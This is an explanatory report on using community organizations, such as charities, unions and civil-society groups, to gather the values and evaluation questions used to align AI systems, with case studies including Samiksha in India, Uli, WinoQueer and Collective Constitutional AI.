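# Community organizations as intermediaries for gathering the values that AI systems are trained on

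## How do people's values get into an AI system?

A large language model generates text by predicting which words are likely to follow a given passage. Developers first train it on a very large collection of human writing, after which it can continue almost any text, including abusive or false text. They then train it to be an assistant that answers questions, declines some requests and keeps to a certain tone. Researchers call the effort to make such a system behave in line with human goals and values "alignment". Somebody has to decide which answers are good. This is easy for arithmetic, but for a question about religion or a dispute with an employer, the decision depends on values, which differ from person to person.

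Developers usually take the value judgements used to shape AI systems from their own staff, from people who do small paid tasks online, or from survey respondents. Some projects instead go through community organizations, such as charities, unions and congregations, which already have ties to the people whose views the developer wants. Judgements from any of these sources can enter through the comparisons people make between a model's answers for training, through a written statement of how the model should behave, and through the tests developers use to find what to fix.

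### Preference data

The dominant method of training on human judgements is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides it into four steps. First, people known as annotators rank several of a model's answers. Where more than one person has judged the same answers, the developer combines their rankings, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a second program, the reward model, to score any possible answer based on those rankings. Finally, the developer adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The records of which answers people judged better are called preference data. Direct preference optimization, a related method, also needs preference data but does not use a reward model.

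Combining the rankings can erase a minority's preference. Suppose 60 of 100 annotators prefer an answer that refers a worker to a government office, and 40 prefer one that first discusses the risk of dismissal. A majority vote records only that the first answer is better. The developer could instead train the reward model on the percentages, which Coyne considers more appropriate when the aim is to learn what a population thinks.

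Preference data can reflect the values of the researchers who collect it instead of the annotators' own. Coyne quotes the OpenAI researchers who in 2022 described an early use of the method: "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study". They wrote the instructions, answered questions about difficult cases, and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Researchers at Anthropic, another AI company, let their annotators interpret "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves. Coyne distinguishes three jobs an annotator might do: extending the designers' judgement to cases they have no time for, giving evidence about facts or about what a community believes, or exercising authority as a representative of the public. Few developers tell annotators which of these they want.

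A comparison between two answers also does not record why a person preferred one or how strongly. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analysed 1,500 short statements in which English-speaking crowdworkers in 75 countries described how a model should behave. Truthfulness came up in 49% of the statements, and every other value in less than a quarter. But people meant different things by truthfulness. Some wanted cited sources, some expert opinion, and some unpopular views. Many also separated what a model should do by default from what it should do on request, a distinction that a choice between two answers cannot express. The statements averaged 40 words, so they show what was on people's minds more than what they would conclude after reflection.

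Some answers may not express a preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, cite decades of research in which people answered survey questions without holding an opinion, or made one up on the spot. When they removed the most inconsistent annotators from existing preference data, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. This problem applies to any source of judgements, including people recruited through a union or a church.

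### A written constitution

In AI development, a constitution is a written statement of how a model should behave, which developers use in training. Anthropic has trained its Claude models with such documents since 2023 and published a new one in January 2026. The company treats the new constitution as the final authority, and all other training must be consistent with it. A Claude model uses the constitution to generate material that Anthropic can train later models on, including conversations where the constitution is relevant, answers that fit its values, and rankings of possible answers. The rankings replace human comparisons, so one sentence in the constitution can affect a very large number of judgements that no person makes individually.

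OpenAI's counterpart is the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the company trains its models to follow the document and tests them against it, but writes it mainly for human readers. The models still depart from it because training can lag behind changes to the text and cannot cover every situation, and a model may learn to give the right answers for reasons that fail elsewhere. Adding a sentence to a constitution therefore does not guarantee that a model will behave as it describes.

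Company staff write both documents. Dozens of OpenAI employees have contributed text to the Model Spec, and OpenAI also collects public comments. Anthropic sought feedback from outside experts. In a variation called collective constitutional AI, a group outside the company chooses the principles.

Some evidence suggests that the rules depend on who supplies them. For *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) held eight online focus groups with 44 people from four groups in the United States: women, Latino people, African Americans and Southeast Asians. The participants discussed sample chatbot replies, and the researchers turned their comments into 38 rules, then compared these with the rules developers had written for three models. Ten of the 38 dealt with impartiality, compared with one of the 23 rules for DeepMind's Sparrow and none of those for Claude or Meta's Llama 2. Only five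 were about avoiding harm, compared with 25 of the 57 for Claude. The comparison is limited because the researchers had picked borderline cases of offensive speech about these same groups, which may have drawn attention to bias, and because Anthropic has since replaced the list of principles they examined.

### Evaluation sets

An evaluation set is a collection of test questions with criteria for grading a model's answers. It shapes training only indirectly, when a developer responds to a poor score, perhaps by collecting new training data, rewriting a rule, or choosing a different version of the model to release.

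Hamna, Bhat and colleagues (2025), in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up*, produced such a set for health questions in three Indian languages. They interviewed five civil-society organizations about what people ask, then paid local workers to write questions and grade three models' answers. *UPDESH* (2025), a project on training data for Indian languages, repeated the collection method with a non-profit, gathering 4,399 questions in 11 languages and using them to make 91,982 head-to-head comparisons between model versions. A developer can use results like these to decide which version to keep, so a villager's question about insurance may influence a model without becoming training data.

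The grading criteria can carry values too. *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) describes an OpenAI project in which about 1,000 people rated and wrote criteria for good answers to contested questions. The cleaned dataset contains 986 questions and around 15,000 criteria, some of which conflict. For example, on a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, while another wanted the relevant Islamic context. A shorter version keeps up to four compatible, highly rated criteria per question, and Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that it often reflects the dominant views among participants. In a follow-up study with 982 people, individuals preferred the answer that scored higher on the criteria a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The scores predicted the group's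 average ranking better, putting about three-quarters of pairs in the right order.

### The usual suppliers

Company staff are the quickest source of values. They know what training can achieve, and they can keep a long document consistent. They supply the judgement of people who work at an AI company, which is a fault only if the developer claims otherwise.

A crowdwork platform is a website, such as Prolific or Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people sign up individually to do small paid tasks. It collects large numbers of judgements from many countries quickly, but it misses people who don't have an account or a suitable device, or who don't know the working language. Hamna and colleagues also point out that the platform side decides what counts as an acceptable submission, and that workers have little room to object that the question was the wrong one.

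Survey companies maintain panels of people who have agreed to answer surveys, and draw samples from them that match a population by age, sex and similar traits. The match covers only the traits the company has chosen, and panel members still answer alone. Researchers may also add their own conditions for taking part. *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* (2026), a study of cultural values in language models, admitted only people who were at least somewhat familiar with such models, on the reasoning that they would give better-informed answers. This excluded people who had never used a chatbot, even if their employer or clinic was about to introduce one.

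Opinion polls put fixed questions to a sample of a population. Large international polls already exist, so a developer can compare countries at little cost. However, a poll can only measure what it asks about. *LKValues* (2026) argues that international question banks might under-represent ideas that matter in Sri Lanka. To fill the gap, it asked seven chatbots, including ChatGPT and DeepSeek, to suggest Sri Lankan values, and added 15 to its survey. Any blind spots of existing models could therefore pass into the survey meant to correct them. Local organizations could have suggested values instead.

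Random selection, or sortition, means choosing the members of a deliberating group by lottery from a whole population. Everyone has the same chance of an invitation, and those who accept have time to hear evidence and change their minds. However, a lottery can miss small minorities. If one person in 200 is a farmworker, a lottery for 100 seats will select no farmworkers about 61% of the time (0.995 to the power of 100). Organizers can reserve seats for such groups, but they must know beforehand which groups matter to the question.

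Published research often leaves the quality of these sources unclear. For *Who Annotates in NLP?* (2026), Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology published between 2018 and 2025. The papers gave some information on recruitment for 90.4% of tasks, but on annotators' language proficiency for only 24.0% and on their training for 18.7%. Papers that used people to evaluate models reported less than papers that built datasets. Company publications can be even vaguer. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), which describes the survey behind the CoVal criteria, lists participants' countries and mentions that they had to be able to read English, but does not say how the company found them.

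### Community organizations and where the idea comes from

A community organization is a non-profit body with standing ties to a group of people. Many writers use "civil-society organization" to mean much the same thing. A charity has ties to the people who come to it for help, and an advocacy group has ties to those who support its cause. Members of a congregation share a faith and usually a meeting place. Unions and cooperatives have members, who often elect the leadership. A community organization acts as an intermediary when it stands between an AI developer and the people whose values the developer seeks.

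A project can have "community" in its title without involving a community organization. Bergman and colleagues call their method community-centred because they grouped participants by a shared identity and deferred to their preferences, but an outside vendor recruited all 44 participants.

Organizations were involved from the start in participatory design, the tradition this work comes from. Birhane, Isaac and colleagues (2022), in *Power to the People?*, trace it to Scandinavian researchers of the 1970s and 1980s who wanted to give workers more control over wages and the division of tasks. One strand of that work helped unions understand new technology and bargain with employers over it. Large American companies took up participatory design in the same years, but they involved office workers to make better products at lower cost, whether or not the workers benefited.

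AI researchers adopted participation late, at first mostly through crowdwork. More than 49,000 workers in 167 countries checked the images for ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million labelled pictures. Later projects gave participants more say. Over 400 people from more than 20 countries formed Masakhane, an online group that builds machine translation for African languages, and their work ranged from supplying text to building models. Birhane and colleagues treat the history of participation as a source of both methods and warnings. In the 1920s, for example, British colonial administrators in Africa governed through local chiefs and claimed legitimacy from the arrangement. Critics now use the term "participation-washing" for consultation that makes a decision look shared when participants had no influence on it.

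### Five roles, in one invented case

Suppose a seasonal farmworker tells a chatbot that the farm owes them three weeks' wages and that they might lose their job if they complain. A standard answer would be to keep records and file a complaint with the labour authority. That may be legally correct but still poor advice, for example if the worker sleeps in a cabin the farm owns. The chatbot's developer wants to know what a good answer would be, so it asks local organizations.

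A community organization can act as a recruiter. For example, a parish might invite workers from nearby farms to an evening session where they compare pairs of answers in their own language. The parish finds the participants, provides a room and vouches for the developer, but each worker judges the answers alone. The developer gets preference data from people who would probably never have joined a crowdwork platform. Recruitment is organizations' most visible role. *RelAItionship Building* (Kim, Balloli and colleagues, 2025) reviews participatory AI projects and finds that organizations were the most common route to participants.

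A community organization can serve as an informant about needs. For example, caseworkers at a legal-aid charity that has handled hundreds of wage claims can tell the developer which questions people ask, how they phrase them and which advice has gone wrong. The developer uses this to build an evaluation set. One criterion might be that the AI system should find out who owns the worker's housing before it recommends confronting the employer. The five organizations that Hamna and colleagues interviewed had this role.

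A community organization can host a discussion. For example, a workers' cooperative might hold a meeting about what a chatbot should tell workers who haven't been paid. Some members want every unpaid worker to complain immediately, because silence encourages the employer. Others would wait until the season ends. After two hours, most of them agree that the chatbot should describe the confidential options first and leave the decision to the worker. A developer could put that sentence in a constitution. The same people might not have arrived at it by comparing answers one by one.

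A community organization can act as a spokesperson. For example, an advocacy group might send the developer a position paper on behalf of farmworkers, who don't speak to the developer themselves. This is fast, and the group may see patterns that individual workers cannot, but the developer has to trust that the paper matches what farmworkers would say.

*Keeper of data.* Records from the sessions could identify workers and the farms that owe them money. A union stores these records, lets the developer use them for testing under agreed conditions, and can refuse further uses. In the best-known precedent, Māori speakers in New Zealand recorded and annotated 300 hours of their language in ten days in 2018. Birhane and colleagues recount that the community then set its own rules for the data and kept it from outside companies, so that others would not shape the future of the language.

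A single union could fill all five roles, and in practice the roles overlap. They differ in how much of the input the organization handles. The parish affects who takes part, while the advocacy group decides what the developer hears.

### The case for this route, and the case against

Supporters' first argument for working through community organizations is that people trust them. People who fear an employer or an immigration office have good reason not to answer a stranger's questions about work. One of the five researchers whom Kim and colleagues interviewed said that what a university has done to a community before always affects its academics' work there. An organization that has helped people for years can make them more willing to trust a project. However, Kim and colleagues interviewed only researchers, and they call for later studies to include community groups.

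A second argument for working through community organizations is that many of them work directly with poor, rural or otherwise marginalized people, whose voices rarely appear in ordinary datasets, as Hamna and colleagues note. But working with these organizations does not guarantee that such people take part. In Hamna and colleagues' own project, the organizations gave interviews, while Karya, a partner that provides paid digital work, recruited the fifteen people who wrote and graded questions. All fifteen already used chatbots regularly.

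Community organizations' main strength as intermediaries is probably their knowledge of local context. The Collective Intelligence Project, a group that promotes public input into AI, recruits through Prolific for its worldwide Global Dialogues. For a pilot in India, it worked with civil-society organizations instead because, according to its *Jhilmil* page, they often combine an understanding of local circumstances with expertise in the subject. The page adds that these organizations have strong incentives to shape the debate about AI. Those incentives make them willing partners, but also mean that they have aims of their own.

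One objection to relying on community organizations is that the public did not elect them. Even a union with fair elections answers to its members and not to the farmworkers who never joined. Someone who belongs to a union, a parish and a cooperative may be heard three times, while someone who belongs to none may not be heard at all. Choosing participants by lottery gives both people the same chance of being heard. Coyne argues that annotators can hold real authority over a model's behaviour only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, a kind of "mini-legislature", and the developer agrees to be bound by them. But Birhane and colleagues hold that no participatory exercise convened by a private company can stand in for democratic politics, and that limit applies to a company's citizens' assembly chosen by lottery as much as to its meeting with a charity.

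How much the objection matters depends on what the developer is asking for. If the developer wants evidence, it matters little whether the organization was elected. When caseworkers report that a certain kind of advice gets people dismissed, the report is true or false whoever appointed them, and Coyne notes that often only people in the right position can foresee how a decision will cause harm. The objection matters more if the developer wants someone to settle a disagreement about values, such as whether a chatbot should encourage one worker to take a personal risk for the benefit of the others. A legal-aid charity can describe that risk better than a random group of citizens could, but it has no better claim than they do to decide whether the chatbot should urge anyone to take it.

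## What do organizations do in projects that work through them?

Samiksha, a project that tests language models in Indian languages, is one of the better documented attempts to involve community organizations in making an AI evaluation. Three partners run it: Microsoft Research India, the Collective Intelligence Project, and Karya, which pays people in India to produce data for AI systems. The pilot, which ran between June and August 2025, was the health test by Hamna and colleagues described earlier. A larger version also covers law, finance and education.

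Samiksha is an evaluation project, and the partners did not train a language model on its questions or judgements. The organizations mainly provided information about needs. They had no say in which members of the public took part, because Karya recruited the workers.

### Karya and its partners

The Collective Intelligence Project designed the pilot, Microsoft Research India advised on method, and Karya handled recruitment and data collection. By January 2026, Karya had signed up 134,565 workers, 58.1% of them women, according to its *End of The Year 2025*. The workers do small digital tasks such as recording speech, transcribing and translating. Foundations support Karya, which counts Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and the Indian government among its partners.

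Karya falls between a community organization and a crowdwork platform. It seeks out and trains rural and low-income people whom other platforms tend to miss, but they join individually and complete paid tasks on an app. Karya has paid $3.2 million in wages so far, or about $24 per registered worker. Some have earned hundreds of dollars, so most have probably earned very little, and Karya is unlikely to know them as a union knows its members.

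Some of Karya's other projects collect judgements about values directly. In Project Sanmati, Karya worked with 20,000 low-income women in eight states to identify gender bias in six Indian languages. The project produced more than 15,000 sentences, which Karya plans to use to build a test of gender bias in datasets.

Before Samiksha, Karya and Microsoft researchers had already evaluated language models together. The *Pariksha Tech Report* (2024) describes a project in which Karya's workers compared models' answers, and calls it the first known effort to involve rural and marginalized communities in such work. *PARIKSHA*, by Watts, Gumma and colleagues, reports 90,000 human evaluations of 29 models in ten Indian languages. Samiksha kept the paid workers and added an earlier stage in which researchers asked civil-society organizations what the test should cover.

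### What the health organizations contributed

For the pilot, the researchers emailed healthcare organizations, and five agreed to take part without pay: ARMMAN, Eka Care, iLab, KHPT and Khushi Baby. Four of them had already deployed a chatbot. Each organization chose its own representative. In each interview, one researcher asked questions and another took notes. They made no recordings.

Hamna and colleagues had planned to ask organizations for sample questions with ideal answers, but soon switched to open conversations about whatever each organization knew best. One representative said a chatbot could give people information about sexual health without stigma and help those who put off seeing a doctor because of the cost. Another described a chatbot that had failed because health workers preferred to ask a colleague or search the web. Several points concerned women, who might find it easier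 to raise a sensitive question with a chatbot than with their family. The researchers therefore kept reproductive health in the test but let workers skip any topic.

The researchers sorted their notes into 15 themes and merged these into eight, including maternal health, care for older people and access to local clinics. They added a category for everything else and wrote sample questions for each theme. In one question, a patient cannot speak freely with her gynaecologist because the doctor tells the patient's mother everything, and she wants to see someone else without making it awkward. A test built from medical examinations would probably not include this question, since answering it takes more than medical knowledge.

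The organizations also described what a good answer looks like. They wanted a chatbot to begin by asking for important details that people often leave out, to use familiar language, and to reassure the user without prescribing treatment. They warned against treating the user as an isolated individual when relatives may influence or make the decision.

The Collective Intelligence Project's *The Road to the India AI Impact Summit* illustrates this last point with a legal question. A woman tells a chatbot, in a mixture of Hindi and English, that her husband sometimes hits her. She does not want to send him to jail, but asks what she can do to be safe. The chatbot replies in English that she can complain to a protection officer or apply to a magistrate under the 2005 law on domestic violence. The reply is correct, but it does not address her wish to keep her husband out of jail.

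A better reply, modelled on the experience of a helpline counsellor in New Delhi, offers her a confidential conversation first and gives the number of a 24-hour women's helpline. Another, which draws on legal organizations in southern India, explains that a court can order her husband not to harm her, which is different from sending him to jail. Both replies respect her wish to protect herself without having him imprisoned. The Collective Intelligence Project wrote them as illustrations and does not report whether women in this position prefer them.

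The organizations sometimes disagreed. One favoured a reassuring answer even if it was slightly optimistic, for example telling a patient that medication will help and directing them to a nearby clinic. Another wanted a complete and accurate answer with references. This is partly a disagreement about values, because it concerns how much accuracy to give up for comfort. Organizations also reported that community health workers tend to prefer short answers, whereas patients and their carers like longer and more reassuring ones. Hamna and colleagues combined the advice into broad criteria without taking a side, and left the workers to decide between actual answers.

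The organizations were willing to help but had little time. They could manage a few one-hour sessions over the course of the project, but not writing questions with ideal answers or grading large numbers of answers against detailed criteria. Their representatives also said repeatedly that they were reporting their own experience, and that this could not replace input from users. They thus declined to speak for users, although having them do so might have saved the project time.

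The grading criteria left out much of the organizations' most distinctive advice. The pilot tested single replies, so a chatbot could not earn credit for asking a question and then using the answer. The researchers reduced the advice to clarity, helpfulness, accuracy and completeness, which would suit almost any chatbot in any country. The organizations' influence is easier to see in the topics and sample questions.

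### From interviews to test questions

Karya recruited 15 workers for the next stage, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. Eleven were women, all were between 19 and 36 years old, and 14 had an undergraduate or graduate education. This is a narrow group for testing health advice. Nobody was old enough to have much personal experience of the illnesses of later life, although they could write about their parents and grandparents.

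Each worker wrote about 50 questions, spread evenly over the topics. Most had previously done tasks with a fixed procedure, such as transcription, and at first found it hard to invent questions. Coordinators gave them examples and individual feedback, and discouraged questions that sounded like they came from a textbook. The group produced 810 questions, 270 in each language.

Many of the questions are about family as much as medicine. One woman had a Caesarean section six years ago and now wants a vaginal delivery, while everyone around her says it is time for another child. Another writer's older relatives say a baby should be breastfed immediately, but doctors prevent it. A third has diabetes and doesn't feel like taking medication. A model that only lists the medical facts may not help these people act.

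The examples also influenced what the workers wrote. A sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites, and one about avoiding mango and jackfruit in pregnancy may have prompted a question about papaya leaves. The workers therefore wrote partly about their own concerns and partly about topics suggested by the researchers' examples, which drew on the interviews. Their questions also tended to be less urgent than those people ask when something is wrong. Neither round of Samiksha included a comparison with questions written without the interviews, so nobody knows how much the organizations' involvement changed the test.

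Real chatbot conversations seemed likely to supply the urgency that the invented questions lacked. Two organizations shared questions that users had sent to their chatbots, with the users' consent. The workers translated 260 of these into each of the three languages, 780 in total, and adapted them to local circumstances. They found this straightforward, unlike inventing questions, but the results were hard to use in a test. Many made sense only as part of a longer conversation, and some contained specialist terms that non-experts could not easily translate. One asked how to take "the shadow pill", probably a literal translation of Chhaya, an Indian contraceptive whose name means shadow. Hamna and colleagues left all 780 out of the evaluation and used only the newly written questions.

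### Human and automated judges

The researchers put the 810 questions to three models: Alibaba's Qwen3, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Sarvam-M, which was built by an Indian company. Twenty-three workers, 12 of whom had also written questions, judged the answers. For each of the four criteria, they chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" and explained the choice in a voice note. In a separate task, they saw two answers side by side and picked the one they preferred, without any guidance on what makes an answer good.

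The team did not write correct answers for the workers to check against, because that would have taken a lot of doctors' time and many of the questions have no single right answer. But an answer can sound helpful and still be medically wrong. The workers said they found accuracy hard to judge and were more confident about clarity and relevance. Hamna and colleagues conclude that experts should grade accuracy and safety separately.

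Two language models, GPT-4o and Sarvam-M, then graded the same answers under the same criteria. Developers often use models as graders because they are fast and cheap. If the models' grades matched the workers' grades, a developer could ask people for their criteria once and use a model for all later grading.

The workers and the automated judges agreed very little. Across individual answers, the correlation between the workers' scores and either automated judge's scores was about 0.13, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between the two automated judges was about 0.40. Agreement was weakest on helpfulness, where the correlation between the workers and Sarvam-M was 0.02, too small to distinguish from chance. The automated judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while the workers marked answers down for missing information, subtle errors and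 awkward language.

A developer who relied on the automated judges alone would have received different feedback from what the workers gave. This does not prove that the workers were right. People's ratings vary for many reasons, including tiredness and different standards, and this variation lowers any correlation. The automated judges' scores also varied so little that there was not much to correlate.

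The differences mattered less for a simple ranking. All the judges put Llama last in side-by-side comparisons. The workers preferred Qwen3 overall, and Sarvam-M, acting as a judge, also preferred Qwen3 to itself, but GPT-4o preferred Sarvam-M. Hamna and colleagues suggest using automated judges to sort large numbers of answers and people to check the important or risky cases.

### The larger version

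The partners then extended the method to 11 languages, counting Indian English, but their figures for its size differ. The Collective Intelligence Project reports more than 25,000 questions in six domains and over 100,000 human evaluations. *Samiksha*, the technical report by Bhat, Hamna and colleagues, gives 23,785 questions in four domains and about 150,000 human evaluations. Karya also counts four domains. The technical report is the most detailed of the three accounts, and it counts only questions that passed a check by language experts. The Collective Intelligence Project lists agriculture as an example domain, so its total may include work outside the published test.

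Bhat and colleagues interviewed 14 organizations, again without paying them. Their breakdown by domain adds up to 13: four each in health and law, three in finance and two in education. Seven of the organizations already had chatbots. As in the pilot, the researchers turned the interviews into eight themes per domain, and workers recruited by Karya wrote the questions. There are now about 540 questions for each combination of language and domain.

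The grading criteria changed too. Workers now said whether they would trust an answer completely, trust it after checking, or want an expert to look at it, rather than having to judge whether it was accurate. A new criterion asked whether the answer showed understanding of their local context. This restored some of what the pilot's criteria had lost.

Bhat and colleagues' scoring method contains its own value judgements. Workers tick any faults they see in the content of an answer. An answer with no faults receives 3 points, one with a single fault 2, and one with two or more 1. The researchers score language the same way, convert trust and local knowledge to the same scale, and average the four scores. Under this formula, an answer that is too long loses as many points as one that fails to answer the question. An organization that helps people in an emergency might weigh these faults very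 differently.

The workers rated 14 models, which scored an average of 2.57 out of 3. The best model, a version of Qwen3, scored 2.68. The models' scores differed most on understanding of local context. Some models answered Bengali questions as though the user lived in Bangladesh, recommending payment services common there instead of those used in India. When workers compared two answers, they called both bad 23.8% of the time and both good only 0.6% of the time.

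One question, similar to the farmworker's problem described earlier, concerns a contract worker who has no written agreement about pay, earns very little despite working hard, and feels unable to quit. GPT-5 suggested raising the matter with the personnel department, resigning and asking for a final settlement, and claiming unpaid wages under labour law. Bhat and colleagues criticize the answer for not reflecting how constrained the worker was or what they could realistically do next.

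GPT-5 was also the model on which workers and automated judges disagreed most. All four automated judges rated it highly, and it came first in their combined ranking but last in the workers' ratings. Bhat and colleagues call this the "GPT-5 paradox" and suspect that automated judges reward certain patterns in its writing. Across all models, the rank correlation between workers and automated judges was 0.27, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no association.

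But when the workers compared answers side by side, they ranked GPT-5 second, close behind Google's Gemma 3. This may be because GPT-5's long, jargon-filled answers had many of the listed faults but still contained more useful information than the alternatives. The result depended on whether the researchers asked people to find faults or to choose an answer, so the fault ratings alone don't show that Indian users disliked the model.

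Automated judges improved when the researchers showed them examples of ratings on which two workers had fully agreed. Sarvam-M's ranking of the models moved much closer to the workers' ranking, and GPT-5 fell from first to sixth place. This could link evaluation to training. Bhat and colleagues note that a developer could use a judge close to human preferences as a guide while adjusting a model, but they warn that an uncalibrated judge would be risky in that role. In Samiksha, they used the examples only to improve the grading.

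### Organizations as reviewers

In the larger version, organizations described what they wanted and also saw models' answers. Eleven experts from six organizations joined online workshops on health, education and finance, where they rated and discussed a small selection of answers.

The health experts objected to answers that recommended yoga or home remedies alongside advice to see a doctor. They argued that in an urgent case, people afraid of a diagnosis may choose the remedy and delay care. A worker rating the same answer might find the extra suggestion helpful. Here the organizations contributed knowledge of what people tend to do after receiving advice, which a typical user could not easily supply.

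In the education workshop, a participant from Nagaland, a state in India's northeast, observed that chatbots tended to recommend courses in digital technology, but young people there more often hope to move to a large city and train for beauty and spa work. The finance experts found that many answers assumed the user had a bank account and knew financial terms, while many low-income women in rural areas borrow informally. They wanted a chatbot to ask why someone needs money, and how much, before giving advice.

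Accounts of what the workshops achieved differ somewhat. The Collective Intelligence Project says experts validated the workers' evaluations by reviewing a representative sample and confirming that it matched their own judgement. Bhat and colleagues say the experts discussed a small, selected set of questions, mostly in English, and acknowledge that this limited what the experts could say about other languages. They also held no workshop on law, the domain where workers least trusted otherwise good answers. The workshops are better evidence of what experts notice than of whether the workers' 150,000 judgements were sound.

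### Use by AI developers

Other developers have begun to use the method. *UPDESH* collected questions the same way the pilot did and used the results to compare versions of a model during development. The Collective Intelligence Project reports that a group in Sri Lanka ran a small version of the process, and that Brazil and Uganda have expressed interest.

Anthropic has made the most specific public commitment. In February 2026, it announced that it was working with Karya and the Collective Intelligence Project on evaluations in areas such as agriculture and law (Anthropic, 2026). Experts from two Indian non-profits, Digital Green and Adalat AI, were to take part. The company expects the results to inform how it improves future models, and intends to publish the evaluations.

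The same announcement says that Anthropic's models had already improved in ten Indian languages, and attributes this to a separate effort to select better training data, which began six months earlier. The improvement is therefore not evidence that the organizations' input had changed a model. Anthropic also supports Adalat AI's legal helpline, which runs on Claude. This gives the non-profit practical knowledge of how Claude performs and a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic.

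### Activists as annotators: Uli

In other projects, people with ties to a cause or community have done the work that Samiksha gave to Karya's workers. In India, the civic technology group Tattle and the Centre for Internet and Society, a research organization, developed Uli, a browser tool that helps people deal with gendered abuse on social media. They needed examples of such abuse in Indian languages.

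For *The Uli Dataset*, Arora, Jinadoss and colleagues (2023) collected Twitter posts in Hindi, Tamil and Indian English. Eighteen activists and researchers, all of whom had experienced or studied online abuse, labelled more than 7,000 posts in each language. These annotators identified as women or as members of the LGBTQIA community in South Asia.

The annotators answered three questions about each post: whether it was gendered abuse in general, whether it would be gendered abuse if directed at a person of a marginalized gender or sexuality, and whether it was explicit or aggressive. The second question let them take into account that the same words can hurt some people much more than others. An annotator who has received such messages may recognize a threat that an outsider would read as a joke.

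The project gave the annotators more influence than Samiksha gave its organizations, because the annotators' judgements went directly into the dataset. Many of them are also co-authors of the paper. The dataset can be used to train a program that detects abuse, so the project is closer to training than Samiksha is, although such a program sorts posts and does not answer users. The drawback is that the group is small and deliberately unrepresentative. Its eighteen members know enough about abuse to define it well, but their judgements cannot show how most users would want a platform to treat a borderline post.

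### A survey without an intermediary: WinoQueer

For *WinoQueer* (2023), a test for bias against LGBTQ+ people, Felkner, Chang and colleagues surveyed just under 300 members of that community about the stereotypes and harms they had encountered. The researchers recruited them online, including through the mailing lists and chat channels of LGBTQ+ groups. These groups passed on an invitation but did not interpret the answers or speak for the respondents.

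The researchers turned the reported stereotypes into more than 45,000 pairs of sentences. One sentence in each pair applies a stereotype to an LGBTQ+ person, and the other says the same of a straight or cisgender person. A model that consistently assigns a higher probability to the first sentence has learned the stereotype. Most of the models they tested showed this pattern to a considerable degree.

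This approach lets people describe harm in their own words, and no organization's leadership decides which stereotypes matter. It also scales well, because a single answer can generate hundreds of sentence pairs. But respondents did not discuss their answers with each other, and people outside the groups' networks were less likely to hear about the survey. The method works best for identifying statements that a community finds harmful. It would be less useful for working out what a chatbot should tell someone who is deciding whether to come out to their family.

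Felkner and colleagues also tried to reduce the bias by training models further on text about LGBTQ+ people. Social media posts by community members generally reduced it more than news articles about them did. But this training text came from existing public sources, and the survey respondents supplied material only for the test.

### A university as local partner: the Amplify Initiative

Google's Amplify Initiative collects data about sensitive subjects from local experts. For the initiative's African pilot, Google worked with researchers in the region, including the AI laboratory at Makerere University in Uganda. The local partners brought in 155 experts from Ghana, Kenya, Malawi, Nigeria and Uganda, among them physicians, bankers, anthropologists and human rights advocates.

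Rashid, van Liemt and colleagues (2025) report in *Amplify Initiative* that the experts used an Android app to write and annotate 8,091 questions in seven languages, including Swahili, Luganda and Chichewa. The questions are adversarial, meaning that the experts designed them to draw out a harmful or mistaken answer. A developer can use them to test whether a model handles local misinformation safely.

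Unlike a charity or union, a university laboratory does not usually have members whose interests it represents, but it can find specialists, explain a technical task and check the results. The people it recruited took part because of their occupations. A physician in Malawi knows which medical rumours are dangerous, but may know less about why a patient believes them. Amplify relied more on professional knowledge to write questions than Samiksha, which asked professionals for topics and left the writing to ordinary chatbot users.

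### A standing advisory group: the Equitable AI Research Roundtable

Google set up the Equitable AI Research Roundtable with non-profit organizations, research institutions and universities to advise the company on the social harms of its technology, not primarily to produce a dataset. Its members are experts in law, education, community engagement, social justice and technology. *The Equitable AI Research Roundtable* (Smith-Loud, Smart and colleagues, 2023) describes workshops in which members and Google staff discussed how the company should understand ideas such as equity and vulnerability.

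Because the group is permanent, members can question how a company frames a problem before anyone designs a survey or writes test questions. The organizations in Samiksha had less chance to do this because the partners had decided to build an evaluation before sending the first emails. Members of a permanent group also learn how the company works and can raise a subject again if its staff ignore their advice.

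The influence of roundtable conversations is much harder to trace. A reader can look up a question in an evaluation set and see which model failed it, but a conversation about vulnerability may affect a product years later or not at all. Google staff and roundtable members wrote the 2023 assessment together, so it mainly records what the participants found valuable. The members advise as experts, and the communities they work with did not necessarily choose them as representatives.

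## How did collective constitutions and alignment assemblies find their participants?

Most of the best-known experiments in public input to AI paid survey companies, crowdwork platforms and recruitment vendors to find participants, even when the project had "collective" or "community" in its name. They rarely recruited through community organizations.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans what rules a chatbot should follow, and Anthropic trained a model on the result. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes each decision in the process, from recruitment to testing.

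The survey company PureSpectrum supplied 1,002 adults who matched the US population by age, gender, income and region. PureSpectrum's tools did not allow matching by race. The researchers admitted only people who had read news about generative AI in the previous four months and had discussed it with friends or family in the previous month. In earlier trials without this screen, they had received more spam.

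The participants were probably more interested in AI than the public they represented, because the screen required them to have recently read about AI and talked about it. Huang and colleagues assumed that this would not bias the sample too much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023, but having heard of a product is a much weaker condition.

Participants voted and wrote their rules on Polis, an online tool that shows people short statements and lets them agree, disagree or pass. They could add their own statements after casting 30 votes, but could not discuss statements with each other. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution, because people in the trials had been confused without examples. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes, about 38 votes per person.

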